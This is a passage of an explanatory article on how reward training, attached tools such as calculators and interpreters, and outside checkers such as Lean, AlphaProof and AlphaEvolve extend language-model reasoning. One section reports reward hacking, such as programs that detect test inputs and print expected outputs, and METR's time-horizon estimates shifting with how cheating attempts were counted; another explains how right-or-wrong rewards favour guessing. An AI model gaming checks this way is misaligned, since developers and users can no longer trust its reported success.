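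Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in trained models was already present in their base models. As further evidence, they show that a base model gave high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked only two problems. Distilled models, by contrast, solved more problems than their base models at every number of attempts (k), apparently because they learned new patterns from a stronger model.

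Whether a solution is "already present" in a model is a matter of degree. The softmax function gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts any language model would eventually write any solution, and its pass@k would reach 100%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the fact that 128 to 1,024 attempts are feasible.

With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model did better than the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts they tested. Another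 language model judged the reasoning, so its mistakes could have affected the result.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. Of 25 very hard school problems that the base model solved at least once, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, this was true of five of six problems, after they set aside one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but not all of it.

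Another reply is that the training was too short. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on a wide range of tasks, periodically resetting the reference model used to penalize drift. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what rewards add to prediction alone, but it does refute the claim that such training can never extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for making the order of the problems part of the training method. This could help with problems that a model never solves at first, if learning to solve easier ones prepares it for them.

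### How a rare skill becomes the usual one

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a case where they knew exactly what the base model had learned. They trained small transformers to compute the parity of all 50 input bits. A quarter of the training texts gave intermediate results before the answer, and the rest gave the answer immediately.

The model learned the long format quickly but never learned the short one, so its short answers were guesses. It also learned how common each format was. When sampling, it wrote out the steps 25% of the time and got those answers right. It guessed the rest of the time, so its accuracy was 25% + 75%/2 = 62.5%. Under greedy decoding, it always used the short format, so it did no better than chance even after more than ten million training texts.

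Rewards changed this after very few further examples. Suppose the model writes the steps with probability p, and training then continues only on its correct answers. All of the long answers survive but only half of the short ones, so the new probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round, so its probability rises from 10% to 18%, 31% and 47% in three rounds. Once the probability exceeds one third, greedy decoding also produces the steps, and accuracy jumps to 100%. The threshold is below one half because a short guess often begins with the same bit as the long answer, and the model chooses between stopping and continuing only after that bit. Among texts that begin this way, long ones are in the majority once their overall probability exceeds one third.

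In this account, answers become longer because long answers are more often right, even though length itself is not rewarded. This may also explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 808,000 multiplications, some with the school method written out. When only a tenth or a quarter of the texts showed the steps, accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero during prediction training and then rose to about 100% with rewards. Rewards failed in the hardest case, seven-digit numbers with steps in a tenth of the texts, because the model had never learned to write out the steps during prediction training and so there were no worked answers to reinforce.

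This experiment explains much of the dispute over pass@k. A model that writes out the steps in 10% of its answers, and is always right when it does, would solve 99.5% of the problems within 50 attempts. Rewards therefore added almost nothing to pass@50, but someone who asks once gets the model's most likely answer, and rewards took those answers from useless to perfect. In these experiments, the model learned the method through next-word prediction and then learned to use it through rewards.

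Larger models may combine skills they already have in less obvious ways. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics examples, only 5% of which showed the steps. Rewarding correct answers then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on examples that all showed steps. Accuracy kept rising after that, and the solutions no longer resembled those in the examples. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to draw on its original training text.

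### Adding rewards to pretraining

Some researchers use rewards before post-training begins. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues had a model reason in writing about the next token of an ordinary text and rewarded it when its prediction matched. Any text can then serve as an exercise with a known answer. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a written thought by how much it helps the prediction:

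reward = ln P(actual next token | text and thought) − ln P(actual next token | text)

A thought that raises the probability of the actual token from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of about 0.92. Both papers report better results on later reasoning tests.

These rewards are automatic, but they measure agreement with a text rather than truth. In the corpus where 70% of texts give "Sydney" as the answer, a model rewarded for matching the next word does best by always answering "Sydney". It would be wrong every time, whereas an ordinary predictor that samples its answers is wrong 70% of the time. The method therefore works much better on mathematical texts, where most answers are correct, than on texts full of popular errors.

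### When guessing pays

Rewarding a model for correct answers can train it to make things up, even if every answer is graded accurately. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. When a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, naming a date has an expected reward of 1/365 and saying "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so training favours guessing.

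Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because most tests of language models give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one of which answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain while the other always guesses. Suppose both can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions, and a quarter of the guesses on the other 40 are right. The first model scores 60 and makes no errors. The second scores 70 and makes 30 errors, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard, and developers who want high scores will prefer it.

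Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. This is zero at p = t, positive above it and negative below it, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. Answering with 90% confidence then gains 0.6 points on average, and answering with 60% confidence loses 0.6. The honest model in the example still scores 60, but the guessing model drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

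Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to use this scoring, because a few special tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. The right value of t depends on the use, since a wrong dose in a medical answer does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz.

When OpenAI announced this research in September 2025, it published, as an example, results from two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The last column applies the penalty for t = 0.75 to the published percentages.

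| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong | Points per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | −56 |

The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, although it is wrong almost three times as often. The newer model's results show that developers can train a model to decline far more often while losing few correct answers. Its score with the penalty is still negative, so at this threshold it would have scored higher by declining every question. Both models have successors, so the comparison is better evidence about scoring than about current error rates.

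Rewarding DeepSeek's R1 for correct reasoning greatly improved its math but did little for its recall of facts. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME math problems, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the assistant built from the same base model. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, R1 answered 30.1% of questions correctly, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning hardly helped models recall facts.

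### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also ask a model for its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state a probability q that their answer was right, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

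p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

For a given answer, this is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so it has no reason to give a worse answer just to make its confidence easier to state.

In the experiments, this reward made the models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The method still lets a model guess a birthday, but rewards it for adding that the guess is almost certainly wrong. A user or another program can then decide whether to rely on the guess.

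### Meeting the test instead of the task

Any reward depends on a check, and a model may find ways to pass the check without doing the task. For example, it can write a program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is more serious in training than when a checker filters the answers of a finished model. Training rewards wrong answers that pass the check as much as correct ones, so it can make them more common, whereas in filtering the share of wrong answers that get through stays roughly fixed for a given kind of problem.

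DeepSeek saw this happen when it used a trained network to reward helpful answers. The reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to check mathematics and code, and limited rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* names this problem as the main obstacle to extending the method to tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out that the reward for mathematics and code, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's taste.

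Automatic checks can fail too, because a model can pass them without doing the task as intended. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending only on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated in this way. METR does not consider these figures robust, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, but the spread shows how much the treatment of cheating can change the result.

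## What happens when a calculator, program interpreter or search engine is attached?

Rewards can make a model use a good method more often, but they do not make its arithmetic exact. Balter and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly multiplies two five-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. A pocket calculator always gets the answer right. Developers can connect a model to a calculator, an interpreter that runs computer programs, or a search engine. The model then has to specify the right calculation or document, but the tool produces the result.

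### From the question to the tool and back

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) discusses a word problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves are left. A model can solve this using a calculator and an ordinary program, the host, which passes text between the two.

1. The host gives the model the problem and a description of the calculator.
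2. The model writes "Calculator(200 − 93 − 39 + 6)", followed by a marker that ends the call.
3. The host detects the marker, pauses the model and sends the expression to the calculator, which returns 74.
4. The host adds 74 to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with "The bakery has 74 loaves left."

The model writes a call to the calculator one token at a time, like any other text, and reads the result as part of its input. It uses a program interpreter or search engine the same way, but writes a program or a search query instead.

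In Gao and colleagues' example, a model that wrote out its steps without a tool subtracted the six returned loaves instead of adding them, and answered 62. A calculator would not have prevented this mistake, because 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 equals 62.

### The case for separate modules

Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) at the company AI21 Labs made an early argument for this design in *MRKL Systems*. They point out that a language model has no access to today's exchange rate or the names in a company's private client list. They also argue that neural networks cannot do some kinds of reasoning. They expected larger models to get better at arithmetic, but never to be as robust as a 1970s pocket calculator. In their view, training a model further for each new skill does not solve these problems, because it can damage the skills the model already has.

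In the proposed Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language (MRKL, pronounced "miracle") system, a specialised network called a router sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a smaller language model. If no module fits, the general language model answers. To add a module, developers only have to retrain the router.

Karpas and colleagues tested the step they considered difficult, turning a question into a calculation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this for single-digit additions, and the system then added numbers of up to nine digits without error. GPT-3, which had no calculator, was right 100% of the time with two-digit numbers but only 9% with five-digit numbers.

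Other changes to the questions reduced accuracy more. After training on numbers written as digits, the system correctly answered only 15.6% of questions that spelled the numbers out as words. When it was trained on numbers written as words instead, it answered about 99% of questions correctly, whether the numbers were words or digits. After training on questions with one operation, it got about 1% right when the question had the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?". The calculator made no mistakes, so every wrong answer came from an expression that the model had set up incorrectly.

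Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, use evidence from the study of the brain to argue for modules. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. This ability requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In their view, models have learned formal competence almost completely from next-word prediction, at least in English, but functional competence only unevenly.

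The human brain processes language in a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Brain scans show that this network responds when people read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, yet some can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Conversely, people with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange. Mahowald and colleagues infer that models, too, would probably benefit from separate mechanisms for language and thought. Developers could build them as separate components, or training could produce them inside a single network.

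There is strong evidence that the adult brain separates language from reasoning, but it doesn't show that a machine must separate them. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Aphasia also shows that reasoning can survive without language, but not whether a language model can learn to reason from language. Mahowald and colleagues concede that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence, since texts contain so much information about the world. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this, since it learned to solve most problems from a difficult mathematics competition without a separate reasoning module.

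### Learning where a call would help

A MRKL router needs examples that show which questions belong to which module. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to produce training examples from ordinary text. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few demonstrations of each tool and had it insert possible calls into web texts. They then ran the calls and kept those for which

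L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ threshold

Here L⁺ is the loss on the text after the call when the model is given both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss without the call and the loss with the call but no result. Both losses cover only the next five tokens and give the most weight to the nearest. A call therefore stays in the training text only if its result makes the next few words clearly easier to predict.

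One text gave the approximate length of the Nile as 6,853 km. A call to a question-answering program returned the same figure and lowered the loss by 2.08. In another text, which mentioned "85 patients (23%)", the model inserted a call that pointlessly divided 85 by 23, and the result slightly raised the loss. Filtering calls by their effect on the loss is imperfect, since a search for "fast train success" lowered the loss by 0.92 although it returned a passage about a pop single from 1971.

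This filter favors calls whose results agree with the text, even when the text is wrong. If a text wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, a call that returns "Canberra" makes the next word harder to predict, so the filter will probably remove the call. The method is also inefficient for calculations. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls, because ordinary text seldom contains a number that the reader could calculate from what came before.

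Schick and colleagues trained GPT-J on the texts containing the remaining calls and named the result Toolformer. They tested it on three sets of school mathematics problems, both with calls allowed and with calls blocked.

| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Toolformer, calls blocked | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer, calls allowed | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
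| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

Current models do far better on such problems, so only the comparison still matters. The two Toolformer rows come from the same network, so the tool calls account for the difference between them.

Toolformer called the calculator on 97.9% of these problems, partly because a rule set by the researchers started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. On one test of factual knowledge, this rule led to calls on 98.1% of the questions, compared with 40.3% when the marker had to be the single most likely token. On a set of web questions, the stricter rule led to calls on only 8.5%. On the factual test, the calls made under the stricter rule tended to be for questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

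### Writing a program instead of an answer

Toolformer could make only one call per problem, and many problems need several calculations. In program-aided language models (PAL), Gao and colleagues had the model write a whole program instead. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few examples of word problems with solutions in the programming language Python. Codex wrote a similar program for each new problem, and the interpreter ran it once. The program's output was the final answer and did not go back to the model.

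On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PAL solved 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when the same model wrote out its steps and did the arithmetic itself. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. PAL still solved 61.2%, but the model solved only 23.1% when it wrote out its steps and did the arithmetic itself. In 16 of 25 cases the researchers examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for small and large numbers, so faulty arithmetic was probably the main cause of the drop.

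An interpreter adds seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so arithmetic errors can't explain PAL's own 11-point drop. The unusual numbers may have made it harder for the model to write the right program, or the changed problems may no longer have made sense. Voting also reduced PAL's advantage. When the model solved each original problem 40 times and the most common answer was chosen, PAL scored 80.4% and written steps scored 78.0%. Occasional arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, so voting can remove many of them without an interpreter.

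Another test gave Codex a list of chairs, potatoes, onions, fridges and other things and asked how many vegetables there were. Codex picked out the vegetables and wrote down how many there were of each, and the interpreter added up the numbers. This raised accuracy from 73.0% to 96.7%. But if Codex had left out the onions, the interpreter would have added the remaining numbers and returned the wrong total. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that an interpreter runs a program as written, whether or not the program is right.

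### Looking facts up

A search engine may find facts that no program can calculate, such as a stranger's birthday. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this makes answers easier to trace to a source and to keep up to date. Some systems connect the search more closely to the network. RETRO, for example, uses attention to draw on an external store of text, and kNN-LM adjusts the next-token probabilities by looking up similar contexts.

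Ordinary training still rewards a model for memorising facts, because knowing them lowers its loss. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, removed this reward by putting database lookups in the training texts and excluding the facts they return from the loss. Learning to write the lookup for a birthday then lowers the loss, but memorising the date doesn't. Zhao and colleagues report that their models compete with much larger ones on standard tests. Developers can also correct a fact by editing the database, whereas the models that Davidson and colleagues trained on a new cure continued to accept the old one.

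Retrieval can help even when the retrieved texts were in a model's training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), which drew training and retrieval texts from the same collection, retrieving texts that were also in the training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new ones. This is plausible because Davidson and colleagues found that models often recognise facts that they cannot state. How much retrieval helped also depended on the task, the size of the model and how much text it had trained on.

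### Rewarding answers that involve tools

The developers of these early systems chose when the model should use a tool, or taught it with examples. A model can also learn when to use one from rewards for correct final answers. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the model alternates between reasoning in words and running code, and a checker grades only the final answer. The interpreter keeps its variables between calls, so the model can build on earlier calculations.

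In *ReTool* (2025), the model learned first from prepared examples of code use and then from rewards. During the second stage, it began to run code earlier and correct its own faulty programs, and its answers became about 40% shorter.

Yue and colleagues had found that rewards mostly make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, claim to prove that tools remove this limit. They imagine a problem that requires the output of a random oracle, a function that assigns each input a fixed but random string of m bits. A model with access to the function can look up the string, while a model without it has to guess. If both are otherwise identical, the probabilities of writing a particular solution are related by

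P(without the tool) = P(with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

With m = 20, the model without the tool is about a million times less likely to succeed. The proof is sound but shows little about mathematics, because it assumes a function that nobody can calculate. Multiplication, by contrast, has a known method that a model can carry out in writing.

Lin and Xu's other argument, which is more relevant to real problems, is that some methods a model could use in theory are far too long in practice unless it can run code. For example, a program that checks every number up to ten million can be written in a few dozen tokens, whereas checking each number in writing takes many millions.

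Their experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 512 very hard competition problems. They trained one copy by rewarding correct answers while it had access to Python, and compared it with the original model working only in text. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the copy with Python, and 1.8% only by the original. The original had not received the extra training, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. But training alone is an unlikely explanation, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments, reward training without tools usually lowered the number of problems a model solved when given that many attempts.

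The advantage was about nine percentage points even on the problems that another language model rated least suited to computation. In one solution, the model worked out a likely answer, √3, from a simple case, used code to test it on other cases, and then turned to an algebraic proof.

Lin and Xu also tried to make the model use code earlier. Adding a bonus to the reward made training collapse, because each answer's advantage depends on the group average. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, subtracting the average cancels the reward for correctness and leaves only the bonus. Roughly half the correct answers then become less likely because they used code later than the others. Adding a small, capped bonus to the advantage itself avoided this. The model's first code call moved from about the 4,000th token to the 1,000th, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to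 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same, so using a tool more often is not in itself an improvement.

Two larger models also achieved similar scores while using code at very different rates. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* reports that GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, both with access to code, each scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME. On IMOAnswerBench, a harder test, they scored 77.3% and 76.3%. The first used code on 99.7% of problems and the second on 66.4%. A score with tools therefore doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Measuring that requires testing the same model with its tools switched off, as Schick and colleagues did.

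### The errors that remain

Even with a perfect calculator, a system can fail in several ways. Let c be the probability that the model calls it, s the probability that it then sets up the right calculation, u the probability that it reports a right result correctly, and a its accuracy when it makes no call. Ignoring lucky mistakes, its overall accuracy is

c × s × u + (1 − c) × a

If c and s are 90%, u is 99% and a is 20%, the system is right about 82% of the time. Raising s to 95% would increase this to about 87%, but a better calculator would not change it. In PAL, the model always writes a program and the interpreter's output is the answer, so c and u are both 1. Its 72.0% score on GSM8K is therefore the share of problems for which it wrote a correct program.

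Models trained with rewards still sometimes fail to call a tool when they should. Before Lin and Xu encouraged earlier code use, their model answered one hard AIME problem 16 times and ran no code in four of those attempts. Schick and colleagues found that whether Toolformer called a tool often depended on the exact wording of the question.

A tool's result can also be wrong or unsuitable. Toolformer's calculator rounded everything to two decimal places, so it would return 0.00 for 1 ÷ 1,000. Its search engine often returned passages that did not match the query, and the model could not try another search. Retrieval brings back the problem of popular errors. A model that retrieves three web pages naming Sydney as Australia's capital becomes more likely to predict "Sydney". Schick and colleagues suggest that a few useless results in the training text may discourage a model from relying on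 every result, but they did not test this.

Finally, a model can misreport a correct result. After the host adds 74 to the text, the model still generates the next token from its probabilities and may not copy the number. Similarly, Mahowald and colleagues note that models trained to cite sources sometimes give inaccurate citations. A host can avoid misreporting a result by passing the tool's output directly to the user, but only when that output is the complete answer.

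### How separate is the module?

The calculator is separate from the language model, so developers can test it on its own and replace it without retraining the model. Its results do not depend on how common a number is in the training text. Ben Slama and Armetta found that handing multiplication to an outside program often gave 100% accuracy on simple tasks. They note that the model does not learn to multiply this way, and that it has difficulty with nested calls, where one call needs the result of another.

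The ability to use a calculator is much less separate from the language model than the calculator itself is. In PAL, a person decides in advance that the model will write a program, and in MRKL a separate router decides. In Toolformer and the reward-trained models, the parameters that produce ordinary text also determine whether the model calls a tool and what the call contains. This ability is partly emergent and depends on the size of the model. Schick and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained almost nothing from most tools, although they had the same calculator as the larger ones.

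The comparison with the brain therefore holds only in part. A person with global aphasia may still be able to do arithmetic because the brain can calculate without its language network, but a calculator attached to a language model depends on the text the model sends it. If the model misreads the bakery problem, it sends the wrong expression and the calculator returns 62.

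## How far does a language model get when an outside program judges its output?

Developers can connect a language model to a program that tests its answers, as well as to a calculator or a search engine. The program might follow a plan move by move to see whether it reaches the goal, or check every step of a mathematical proof.

These systems usually combine a language model that proposes answers, a checker that accepts, rejects or scores them, and a search procedure that determines what to try next. The simplest procedure is to prompt the model again. More elaborate ones give the model the checker's feedback or have it modify the best earlier attempts.

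If the checker makes no mistakes, a weak model takes longer to produce an accepted answer, but that answer is still correct. When each independent attempt is right with probability p, the system needs 1/p attempts on average, and if p is zero, it never succeeds. A model that is right once in 10,000 attempts is useless alone, but with an exact checker and one attempt per second, it would find a correct answer in about three hours on average.

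### Plans that a program can check

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. It describes a model as a vast but unreliable source of knowledge that is good at suggesting plans, so any guarantee that a plan works has to come from outside the model.

The main evidence comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Several models attempted 600 puzzles, in both the usual wording and a disguised wording. A program checked the plans but gave the models no feedback. The results below are for prompts with no worked example.

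| Model | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 0% |

The disguise makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, because the rules stay the same. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling roughly similar plans from their training text.

In the proposed LLM-Modulo design, the language model suggests a plan, checkers examine different aspects of it, and the model revises the plan in response to their criticisms. The model can also translate plans into the format the checkers need and help experts write down the rules the checkers apply. Every plan that passes is correct according to those rules, but the system succeeds only if the model eventually proposes a plan that passes.

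When a program criticized its plans for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of Blocksworld puzzles and 70% of package-delivery puzzles. It solved only about 10% of the disguised puzzles, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan that criticism could improve.

Models that reason at length have since done much better, even without a checker. In September 2024, members of the same research group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder problem.

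Their point about guarantees still holds. A user who receives a plan from a model that is right 97.8% of the time cannot tell from that figure whether this plan is one of the failures, but can find out by running it through a checker.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

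If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not establish that the formal statement says what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them stops there, so 2 − 5 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that

2 − 5 + 5 = 5

The proof is valid, but the minus sign does not have its usual school meaning. An author who overlooks this can prove the wrong theorem. A rejected proof is not evidence that the statement is false, since a true statement can have faulty proofs.

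The largest test of this kind of checking came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no version that a person could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

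1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent tools.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accept the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. Computers did nearly all of this work. People only had to judge whether the short formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

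### Searching for proofs with AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. A neural network proposes the next step, and Lean either rejects it or returns an exact description of what remains to be proved. A tree search then uses the network's estimate of how much work is left to choose which unfinished proof to extend. DeepSeek abandoned tree search for ordinary written reasoning partly because its researchers couldn't judge unfinished solutions well enough. Lean removes part of this difficulty because every step it accepts is valid, though a valid step may not lead to a proof.

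Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers automatically translated problems into 80 million formal statements, and that the system learned to find proofs through reinforcement learning on these statements. Even an inaccurate translation could be useful, because it was still a definite statement that the system could try to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised on variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

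Google DeepMind (2024) entered AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including one that only five contestants solved. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and although Lean checked the proofs, it could not check whether the translations were correct.

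The result took several days of computation, compared with the nine hours that contestants have, according to researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). According to the journal's press summary, they acknowledge that the system has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

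### Searching for programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A proof checker can only accept or reject a proof, but other checkers give a score, which allows a search to improve an answer gradually. Google DeepMind used such scores in FunSearch, published in December 2023.

One of its problems was the cap set problem, which uses an n-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, or 3ⁿ points in total. The task is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many to try every selection.

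In FunSearch, the language model wrote a short function that gives each point a priority, instead of listing the points itself. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The function's score was the size of the resulting set. FunSearch stored the best functions, showed some of them to the model and prompted it to write a better one. After many rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 points. The largest previously known set had 496.

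Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, applies the same idea to longer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. The user supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database, the evaluator runs the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs because they differ from the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

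| System | Predictor | Checker | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Network that proposes the next proof step | Lean | Tree search over unfinished proofs |
| FunSearch | Language model that writes a short function | Program that runs the function and scores the result | Selection among earlier functions |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models that change whole programs | Evaluator written by the user | Selection among earlier programs |

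AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses, such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

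The predictor contributes a lot to these results. Random changes to a program usually break it, while a model trained on code tends to propose changes that run and have some purpose. FunSearch took around a million samples from a small model, and its developers saw no benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples and did better with stronger models. A better predictor raises p, so the search needs fewer samples.

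People also contribute more than the table suggests, because the user typically writes the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the evaluator to the measure of fitness in natural selection. Writing one can be hard. Experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding scores that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. For example, if an evaluator tests a geometric condition only at certain points, the search may well find a shape that violates the condition everywhere else.

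Even an exact evaluator verifies only the example it is given. Anyone can confirm that the 512 points contain no line, but FunSearch did not show that 513 points without a line are impossible. That would take a proof that every set of 513 points contains a line.

### Olympiad gold without a proof checker

At the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached gold-medal level without Lean. Each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, for 35 of 42 points. According to a 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum, OpenAI's model used no tools, code or internet and had about as much time as the students, although nobody outside the company knew how much computing power it used. DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved five of the same six problems, also in ordinary language.

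These results are strong evidence that a language model can find difficult proofs without an outside checker. They also show an advantage of working in ordinary language, since nobody had to translate the problems first.

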